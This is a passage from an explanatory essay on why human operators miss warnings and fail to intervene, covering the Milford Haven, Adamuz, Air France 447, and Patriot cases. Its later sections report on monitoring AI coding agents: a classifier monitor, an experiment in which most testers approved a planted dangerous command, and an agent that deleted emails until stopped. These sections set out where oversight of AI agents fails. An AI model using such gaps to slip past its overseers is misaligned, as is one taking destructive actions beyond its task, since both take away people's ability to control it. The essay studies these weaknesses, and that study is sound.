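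Psychologists disagree about why detection declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from background noise, separates two explanations. The watcher may have become worse at telling the two apart, which is a loss of sensitivity (d′). Alternatively, the watcher may want stronger evidence before reporting anything, which is a stricter criterion (c). In the simplest version of the theory,

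share of signals reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of non-signals reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the same function as in the driving example. A watcher with d′ = 2 and c = 0 reports 84 per cent of the signals and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of the non-signals. If c rises to 1, those figures drop to 50 per cent and about 2 per cent. The watcher can see just as well as before but misses three times as many signals.

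Two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963. One found that watchers adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a signal, while the other found that they lost sensitivity, meaning they became worse at telling signals from noise. According to *The vigilance decrement*, researchers have recently questioned the loss of sensitivity, partly because watchers in many studies raise few false alarms. A third possibility is that people stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, and in the data this resembles a mixture of a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity.

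The best remedy depends on the cause of the decline. A clearer display helps a watcher who has lost sensitivity, but does less for one who has learned, correctly, that almost nothing on the screen is a real signal. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A rule that tells operators to stay alert without changing the task is therefore a poor safeguard.

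### Alarm floods

Engineers can spare the operator much of this watching by having a machine monitor the process and sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. This works well for one fault at a time, but a serious fault in a large plant pushes many measurements past their limits within minutes, and each may set off its own alarm. Alarms can then arrive faster than the operator can attend to them, which is called an alarm flood.

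Two widely used documents put the limit at about ten alarms in ten minutes for each operator: Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm flood starts when the rate passes ten in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The limit is a rule of thumb from industrial experience. Three alarms that contradict each other may be harder to handle than ten that all point to one familiar fault.

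The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, went far beyond that limit. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire and upset several of the refinery's units. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady the plant. The control system showed a valve as open when it was closed, so liquid built up in the vessel behind it and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The liquid overfilled a drum there and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

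The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is 25 a minute between two operators, so each faced more than 12 times the benchmark rate. If each alarm took 5 seconds to read and acknowledge, they would have needed about eleven and a half minutes to get through them all, even if they had split the work evenly and done nothing else. The HSE also found that the alarms were poorly prioritised and that the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening.

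More time to read the alarms would have helped the operators only if they could tell which ones mattered. The alarm for liquid in the flare drum warned of the explosion itself, while many others only reflected the general upset. The 711 warnings in Citigroup's pop-up window similarly hid the important one, and pilots of the 737 MAX faced several alerts at once from a single faulty sensor.

### The signal at Adamuz

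Too few alarms can be just as dangerous. On 18 January 2026 a high-speed train run by the private company Iryo derailed near Adamuz in southern Spain, crossed onto the opposite track and hit an oncoming train, killing 46 people. Blasco and Blackburn (2026) report in *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46* that police investigators from the Civil Guard found the signalling system had registered an electrical change consistent with a broken rail at 9.46 pm the day before the crash. The system was not configured to raise an automatic alarm for such changes, "due to the lack of reliability".

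The signal came from a track circuit, which mainly detects trains. It sends a small current through the rails of one section of line. When a train enters the section, its wheels connect the two rails, the voltage at the receiving end drops and the signalling system treats the section as occupied. A broken rail can also disturb the current, but often less clearly, because some current may still flow where the broken ends touch or by another route.

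At Adamuz the voltage fell from about 2 volts to 1.5 and stayed there until the crash, according to The Olive Press' *Adamuz train disaster* (2026). The alarm threshold was 0.78 volts, so the voltage would have had to fall by more than 60 per cent to trigger an alert. A maintenance system had stored the reading, but nobody reviewed it in time. Hitachi Rail GTS Spain, which supplied the signalling system, said the system could detect rail breaks but had been configured as it was because of concerns about reliability.

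Almost 22 hours were therefore available, far longer than any interval allowed for drivers or reactor crews. The people who could have stopped the trains had none of that time, because the first detectable sign of trouble never reached them.

Court-appointed experts thought the most probable cause of the broken rail was a combination of a badly made weld, ground that had given way and the forces of passing trains (RTVE, *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa*, 2026). Two days later the Civil Guard told the judge that the weld had broken the rules and that the track had an abnormal number of defects (RTVE, *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía*, 2026). Although the missing alarm did not cause the break, Spain's transport accident investigators believe that detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment (Sáiz-Pardo,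 *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*, 2026).

Adif, the state company that manages Spain's railway lines, has acknowledged 44 clean rail breaks on its high-speed network since 2017. Track circuits detected only 18 of them (41 per cent), according to Alba's *Investigadores del accidente de Adamuz concluyen que no hay un sistema que* (2026). Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara* (2026) reported that Adif was warned in writing in 2024 that undetected breaks posed a "catastrophic" risk. The investigators of the Adamuz accident concluded that no existing system guarantees detection before the next train arrives. They issued a first recommendation on detection before their final report, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026).

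### Missed events and false alarms

An alarm threshold serves the same purpose as a human monitor's criterion for deciding that something is wrong. Setting it closer to the normal reading catches more real faults but also causes more false alarms. When real faults are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Take an invented railway with 2,000 track circuits and five rail breaks a year, roughly the rate on Spain's high-speed lines. Its detector catches 90 per cent of breaks. On a day without a break, each circuit has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

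P(break | alarm) = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *h* is the share of breaks that the detector catches, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of circuit-days with a new break. There are 730,000 circuit-days in a year. The detector produces about 4.5 real alarms and 730 false ones, so only about 0.6 per cent of its alarms are real. Staff would receive two false alarms a day and wait almost three months, on average, for a real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in a million.

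People who work with such a detector soon stop expecting its alarms to be real. Network security analysts work in similar conditions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they sift through large numbers of alerts, most of them false positives. It is sensible for an analyst to give each alert less attention when most are false, but the analyst will then also give less attention to a real attack. This is the best argument for a configuration like the one at Adamuz, since an alarm that staff have learned to ignore doesn't protect anyone and distracts staff from better alarms.

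An alarm can still be worth having when most of its warnings are false. On the invented railway, staff would investigate about 162 false alarms for each real break. If slowing one train and inspecting the track costs €2,000, the false alarms cost about €324,000 per break found. If one undetected break in 40 leads to a disaster, preventing one disaster costs about €13 million. The Spanish government said it would pay €20 million to the families of those killed at Adamuz, which is only a small part of what the crash cost. At these figures, the false alarms are worth paying for. If the false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the case would be much less clear.

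Instead of sounding a loud alarm or staying silent, the railway could automatically slow the next train whenever a reading looks suspicious, so that nobody in the control room has to decide whether to believe it. Or it could wait to see whether the reading returns to normal. If 95 per cent of the false disturbances cleared within an hour, waiting that long would cut false alarms from 730 a year to about 37, and 11 per cent of alarms would be real. But the alarm would come an hour later, and trains might cross the break in that time. At Adamuz, about 21 hours would have remained after the wait. Whether waiting would work on real track depends on how often harmless disturbances persist. The Civil Guard called the long voltage change unusual, but said that it still needed to be clarified whether an alert was technically possible.

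### Understanding the situation

Noticing an alarm is of little use to an operator who cannot tell what it means. Researchers call an operator's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". The most common definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, gives it three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and predicting what will happen next. For example, a driver might see brake lights ahead, realise that a queue has formed and expect the car in front to stop.

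Operators who are paying close attention can still misjudge a situation when their displays are poor. In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Amid many visual and audible alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and used the override, which worked as designed, to shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

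The operator of an automated process has to understand and keep track of the automation as well as the process itself. Most complex systems have several modes, and the same input has different effects in different modes. Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the operator thinks the automation is doing and what it is actually doing.

Slides by SA Technologies, a company that Endsley founded, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error. Pilots used the same knob to set the A320's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. In that account, the crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, which the display showed as "-3.3", but instead set 3,300 feet per minute, which it showed as "-33". At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as the crew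 intended.

For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with tasks designed to reveal how well they understood the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. Most of the difficulties arose because pilots didn't fully understand how the system worked or lost track of which mode it was in. Gaps in their understanding caused the most trouble in unusual situations when time was short.

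In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that mode errors had changed as automation became more independent. With simple machines, a person selects a mode, forgets about it and then does something wrong for that mode. A modern autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example on reaching a target altitude or to prevent the aircraft from flying too fast. Because the pilot did nothing to cause the change, he or she may not notice it and can then go wrong by failing to act. Sarter and Woods called the result an automation surprise. The crew discovers the problem only when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, and by then has less time to respond.

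### Operators out of the loop

Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch lose their grasp of the current situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested a version of this claim in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem*. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The amount of help varied by group, from none to a program that decided everything. In between, the program made suggestions, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. The program then failed, and everyone had to continue unaided.

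People who had relied on automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been working manually, and the delay was greatest after full automation. The slower groups also had lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris asked about both the facts of the situation and their meaning. People using automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less about what those facts meant for the task.

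This result suggests that the automated groups had not simply stopped paying attention, since they would then have known fewer facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People have to work out how the facts fit together when they make a decision themselves, but may not need to when they watch a program decide. If Endsley and Kiris are right, a camera that checks whether the operator is looking at the screen addresses only part of the problem.

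The experiment was a short navigation exercise in a laboratory, much simpler than flying an aircraft, and it measured the delay in a decision that carried no danger. It also cannot show how much worse the effect becomes after months of reliable automation. But it shows that the problem can arise within one session, long before anyone's skills have had time to fade.

### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone. Search teams needed almost two years to find the wreckage and bring up the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. France's civil aviation accident bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The report's timeline covers the 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the first failure to the impact.

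The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The displayed speed dropped suddenly from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took manual control. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

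The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose. After 11 seconds the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds and then that they were in alternate law. The procedure for unreliable airspeed would have been the next step, but the crew did not connect it with what they were seeing. The other co-pilot read out messages from the aircraft's monitoring screen in a disorganised way, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked several times for a descent. The flying co-pilot pushed the nose down a little, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

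At 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying co-pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose again. About 15 seconds later all three speed displays agreed, at about 185 knots, so the original fault had gone. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. At 92 seconds the other co-pilot took control and the flying co-pilot took it back almost immediately, both without announcing it.

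The captain returned at about 97 seconds. Within moments the stall warning stopped, after sounding for 54 seconds. The aircraft was still deeply stalled, with its nose up, and was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft's forward speed was now so low that the computers treated the sensors' readings as invalid, so keeping the nose up could keep the warning silent. About half a minute later the flying co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, but this made the readings valid again and the warning returned.

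Nobody knows whether this misled the pilots. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that they never mentioned the warning and that the cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew either thought the warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. The second mistake would have been especially dangerous, because the natural response to flying too fast is to raise the nose and reduce thrust. The captain had even less information, because the warning stopped within seconds of his return to the cockpit.

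The crew's controls worked, and the aircraft responded to nose-down inputs both before the stall and more than two minutes after the first failure. The BEA found that the crew did not diagnose the stall and so took none of the actions that could have saved the aircraft. In the NRC's terms, this was at first a failure of Pc, because the crew had a continuous warning and working controls while recovery was still possible. Time became a cause only later, as the aircraft lost height and needed more height to recover.

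The silent stall warning resembles the silent track circuit at Adamuz. In both cases, designers had reason to distrust a measurement under certain conditions and chose to suppress the alarm that depended on it. The people relying on the system therefore could not tell whether silence meant that there was no danger or that the data were unreliable. A message such as "stall warning unavailable" would have been better than silence, though it would have added to the messages in a cockpit that already had too many.

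### Remedies and their costs

Plants can reduce alarm floods by reviewing every alarm, a process that engineers call rationalisation. A team asks what each alarm warns of, what the operator should do about it and how quickly, and removes the alarm if the operator has nothing to do. The team gives each remaining alarm a priority, and software can hide those caused by a fault already on the screen. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew similar lessons from Milford Haven. In its summary, it recommends documenting the response to each alarm, limiting the total to what an operator can effectively monitor, and having critical alarms on flare drums that promptly trigger the removal of liquid.

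The evidence for rationalisation comes mostly from accidents and industrial experience rather than controlled trials, but the case is strong from Milford Haven alone, where no amount of training would have let two people think about 25 alarms a minute. Rationalisation is slow, however. If a team of four spends 15 minutes on each of 2,000 alarms, the review takes 2,000 hours of labour, about a year's work for one person, and the plant has to repeat part of it whenever equipment changes. Deleting an alarm also carries some risk of a missing warning like the one at Adamuz. It is safer to send doubtful signals somewhere else, such as a daily maintenance list, and make a named person responsible for reading it.

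Better displays can make modes harder to confuse. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, as "-3300", which is hard to mistake for an angle of 3.3 degrees. This costs less than redesigning the autopilot, although airlines still have to modify their fleets and pilots have to get used to the change. Removing a mode altogether can be safer still, but it takes away a function that some operators find useful.

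The Air France case is harder to fix with a display. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, which according to the magazine Flying included better pilot training, clearer annunciation on the flight instruments and a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds. An angle-of-attack display would show pilots directly what they can only infer from the stall warning. But these pilots did not respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, so they might not have noticed another instrument either. They would also have needed training to use it, including practice in recognising a stall at high altitude when other instruments were wrong. Simulator time is expensive, and crews can rehearse only a fraction of the faults that might occur.

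Keeping the operator active deals with the problem that Endsley and Kiris found. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task in which the computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and carrying them out. People performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, however, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out part of the task themselves. Keeping operators prepared therefore means accepting worse performance in normal conditions. That may be worthwhile in a plant where one bad recovery could kill people, but not where the automation can stop safely by itself.

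In the same experiment, performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Asking an operator to confirm steps the computer has already worked out may add effort without adding much understanding.

When a job consists only of watching, employers can apply vigilance research by scheduling regular breaks or planting artificial signals. Breaks require extra staff, and the person taking over may lack the background. Airports plant signals by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This makes signals more frequent and gives the watcher immediate feedback, both of which improve detection in experiments. But each fake signal takes time to clear, and operators have to be able to tell quickly when an exercise has ended. Planting signals also suits a scanner much better than a reactor, because a fake signal in a control room could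 prompt an operator to shut down a plant that is working normally.

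## Deciding whether to intervene

An operator who has noticed a problem and understood it still has to decide whether to act. People often leave a working control unused at this point, sometimes even when they have plenty of time.

### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before 5 am on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (Elevator World, 2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after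 the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21 am, and McCluskey died ten days later.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign reminding riders that they could press the emergency buttons. At the end of July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

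Two events are too few to show whether the campaign made a difference. In July a fellow rider was directly in front of the woman when she fell, and news of the February death may have taught people as much as the campaign did. McCluskey's case may also have been unusual from the start. Perez cites research on security camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator nearby after it trapped someone's loose clothing, and firefighters freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

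The video also doesn't show why the February riders didn't press the button. They may have misjudged how much danger the man was in, not known about the button, or thought that only staff could use it. A campaign can teach riders that the button exists and that anyone may use it. After the July accident, the MBTA repeated that anyone can stop an escalator (quoted in Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA*, 2026).

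Washington's transit authority initially did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The fear had some basis, since an emergency stop is abrupt and can injure people who were in no danger. The authority ordered prominent signs for the buttons only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### Pilots who continue to land

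Trained professionals also leave controls unused. Airlines tell pilots to "go around", which means adding power, climbing away and trying again, if an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast when it reaches a set height. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), an official of the foundation said that about 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that only around 3 per cent of those ended in a go-around. At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would continue 388 of them.

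To find out why, the foundation commissioned two worldwide online surveys, one of pilots and one of airline managers. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots thought the criteria for a stable approach were unrealistic, underestimated the risks of continuing and communicated poorly with each other about the decision. Managers paid little attention to whether pilots followed the policy, and the industry had come to accept that pilots didn't follow it.

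Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents, but the evidence for that figure is weak. About 65 per cent of accidents happen during approach and landing, and a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, found that a go-around could have avoided 83 per cent of them. The estimate multiplies these two percentages, which assumes that a go-around would be just as effective against every other kind of approach and landing accident. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so even perfect compliance with the rule on unstable approaches would not have prevented them.

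Going around is also risky. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, there would have been about 39 more such events if all 388 crews in the example had gone around. Few of these would be accidents, but a pilot who is slightly fast above a long, dry runway may reasonably think it safer to land. Blajev and Curtis accept that the foundation's guidelines may encourage go-arounds from approaches of very low risk.

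The 3 per cent figure therefore measures how often pilots follow a rule, and does not show that they make a bad decision the other 97 per cent of the time. Still, the survey found that pilots had low awareness of the risks, which suggests that many continue without making a careful comparison.

### The cost of stopping

Suppose that *p* is the probability of harm if nobody intervenes, *H* is the cost of that harm and *C* is the cost of intervening, including delay, restarting and any new danger. If the intervention would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

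*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

On an escalator, *C* is a short delay and a small risk that another rider falls, while *H* may be a death, so even a weak suspicion justifies pressing the button.

At a hypothetical chemical plant, a shutdown costs $1 million and an explosion costs $200 million, so the threshold for shutting down is a 0.5 per cent chance of an explosion. An operator who sees a 5 per cent chance should shut the plant down, although the shutdown will be needless 19 times in 20. Twenty such shutdowns cost $20 million and prevent, on average, one explosion.

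A manager who judges each shutdown by its outcome will count 19 mistakes. An operator who expects a reprimand for each one will wait for stronger evidence, perhaps until a shutdown would be too late. The operator bears part of *C* immediately, by having to explain the shutdown, report lower production and spend hours restarting the plant. Most of *H* would fall on other people, and on any given day it will probably not happen. So a well-informed operator acting sensibly in their own interest can still run the plant too long.

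Designers can lower *C*. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes controls that change an automated system's behaviour for a limited time, after which the system carries on by itself. For example, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it until a group of small children has passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can steer briefly by hand or tell the system to change direction earlier just this once. The car still finishes parking in each case, so the driver loses little by intervening.

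Automatic resumption also means people don't have to remember to switch the system back on. But it is dangerous if the hazard lasts longer than the pause, so an escalator must not restart while someone may still be caught in it. Choosing between several kinds of intervention takes time, so a menu suits a slowly parking car better than an emergency where the operator has two seconds. Herrmann's proposal is a concept with worked examples, and experiments would have to establish whether people intervene sooner when they have options other than a full stop.

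### Authority to stop

People may also hesitate because they think the decision belongs to someone else. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but a refinery cannot give everyone that power, because stopping a process abruptly can cause the fire or explosion the stop was meant to prevent. US federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Refusing to work does not stop the plant, but according to Perez, the employee best placed to see the hazard has only a right to refuse work that he or she reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury.

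California addressed this gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. According to Perez, the rule that followed requires refineries to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A worker who sees a leak knows whom to tell, and that person can order the shutdown.

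The rule sensibly reserves the order for someone who knows how to bring the unit down safely. But it uses up some of the available time, because the recommendation has to reach the operator, who must then be persuaded. A needless shutdown also costs as much as before. An operator with undisputed authority may still be afraid to use it, so the rule will work best at a refinery that does not punish cautious decisions.

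Perez also examined how often anyone stopped harmful AI systems. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, such as authority to halt the system. For physical harms and AI agents, the missing element was mostly technical. The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates how rarely people stop AI systems, because a system halted before it does harm is unlikely to be reported. The difference between the types of harm is more informative, and suggests that giving people authority to stop AI agents would often help little until those people also have a control that works.

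### Automation bias

An operator with the authority and an easy way to stop a wrong action may still let it through because a machine proposed it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output or overlook its errors. In their work on AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Most approval prompts show the system's decision first.

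*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous action that an AI agent proposes. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and answered the agent's approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured.

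Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and the people caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier for every command would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

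These results do not isolate automation bias, because no group reviewed the same commands from a human colleague. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the failure came from trusting a machine and how much from boredom, haste or not understanding the command. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about it. People who had answered more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it used the results to defend replacing most prompts with the classifier.

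Even so, the 86 per cent miss rate is high enough to allow for these objections. If developers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

### Veto windows and the Patriot missile

When an operator responds too late, a veto lets the action go ahead, but an approval prompt only delays it. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and the operator always judges correctly but responds too late one time in five. Under a veto, 2 wrong actions go ahead. With approval prompts, none do, but 198 correct actions are delayed. Approval is better only if one wrong action does more harm than 99 delays. This is often true of bank transfers. In missile defence, a delay may let an incoming missile through, so designers may prefer to let the system fire unless someone objects.

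In its automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot system engages a target it has classified as a threat unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also misidentified and shot down one American and one British aircraft, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of the eleven objects they appear to have hit were therefore friendly aircraft. Another American fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot system that had tracked it by mistake.

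A crew can use a veto only if it has reason to think the system is wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. SpaceNews reported that the board found most Patriot operations were autonomous and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The equipment meant to identify allied aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly". Hundreds of friendly aircraft were in the sky while the crews were looking for single missiles.

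Training made it harder for the officers who controlled Patriot fire to object to the system's output. For 12 years the Army had taught them to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had faded, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the shootdowns, the Army tried to make operators more vigilant. The engineering psychologist John Hawley led that effort and reported its lessons (Hawley, 2017). Vigilance can help a crew notice a doubtful track, but it helps less if the crew has no other source of information to check the system's output against.

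*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, argues that a gap between the Army's users and the software contractors during Patriot's development led to the malfunction, and that such development decisions set operators up to fail. It accepts that human error also played a part. This is compatible with the other two accounts, since poor software gives a crew misleading information and poor training leaves it less able to recognise the mistake. The three differ mainly in what the Army should have fixed first. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. Without those changes, more involvement would have given crews more decisions to make on the same poor information.

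The manufacturer, Raytheon, drew a different conclusion from the board's report. A spokesman said it confirmed that the system had performed as designed.

The Patriot cases are part of a longer history. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Bode and Watts examined automation in 28 air defence systems from around the world. They also analysed several disasters, including the shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 in 2020. Bode writes that decades of developing, testing and using automated features have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control over specific decisions to use force. Each new function could take over a little more of the work, without the armed forces having to decide at any one time to remove the operator, until the operator was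 still formally entitled to object but had little basis for doing so.

A study of failures cannot show how often crews stopped a wrong engagement, because those cases rarely become famous. It is better evidence of how a veto stops working than of how often that happens. The Patriot cases give designers reason to ask what information an operator could get during the veto window that the automation lacks. If there is none, a longer window will not help much.

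### Approval prompts and AI agents

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97 per cent. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

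Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how this behaviour changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

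People may switch off approval prompts because they have stopped caring, after approving out of habit and tiring of being asked. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users sensibly move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

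The high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If only one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them, which is more than users do. Users also rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, so they are clearly able to refuse, although a plan gives them much more to disagree with than an approval prompt does, including matters of taste. The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence of carelessness, because the testers should have rejected the request and 86 per cent of them approved it.

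The evidence for monitoring is weaker than it looks because users often interrupt as part of ordinary collaboration, not necessarily because they caught something dangerous. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent from people who had already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

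Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because an agent that doesn't have to stop for approval can do more in each turn. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 30, the new user interrupts 0.5 times per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.3 times, even though the experienced user interrupts almost twice as often per turn. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* read the same data more sceptically than Anthropic did, and concluded that experienced users give agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

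Both readings are probably true of different users and different tasks. Monitoring is a reasonable way to supervise ordinary programming, where people can test the result and undo most changes, but a poor way to supervise a quick, irreversible action, which the user may notice only afterwards. A user of the agent OpenClaw had a related problem when it began deleting emails and had to be stopped partway through. Anthropic classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. One of its models made those judgements from limited context, but if the figure is even roughly right, most of a developer's prompts concern actions that the developer could reverse.

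Mitchell and colleagues are less confident that users can keep monitoring well. Programmers who supervise agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that future systems may learn from careless approvals if these become part of the human feedback that developers commonly use to train AI models.

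### Making it easier to decide well

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. The planted-command experiment gives this some support, since people caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. But they caught only 17 per cent even when fairly fresh. Fewer prompts would therefore not be enough if they still looked the same and asked the same kind of question.

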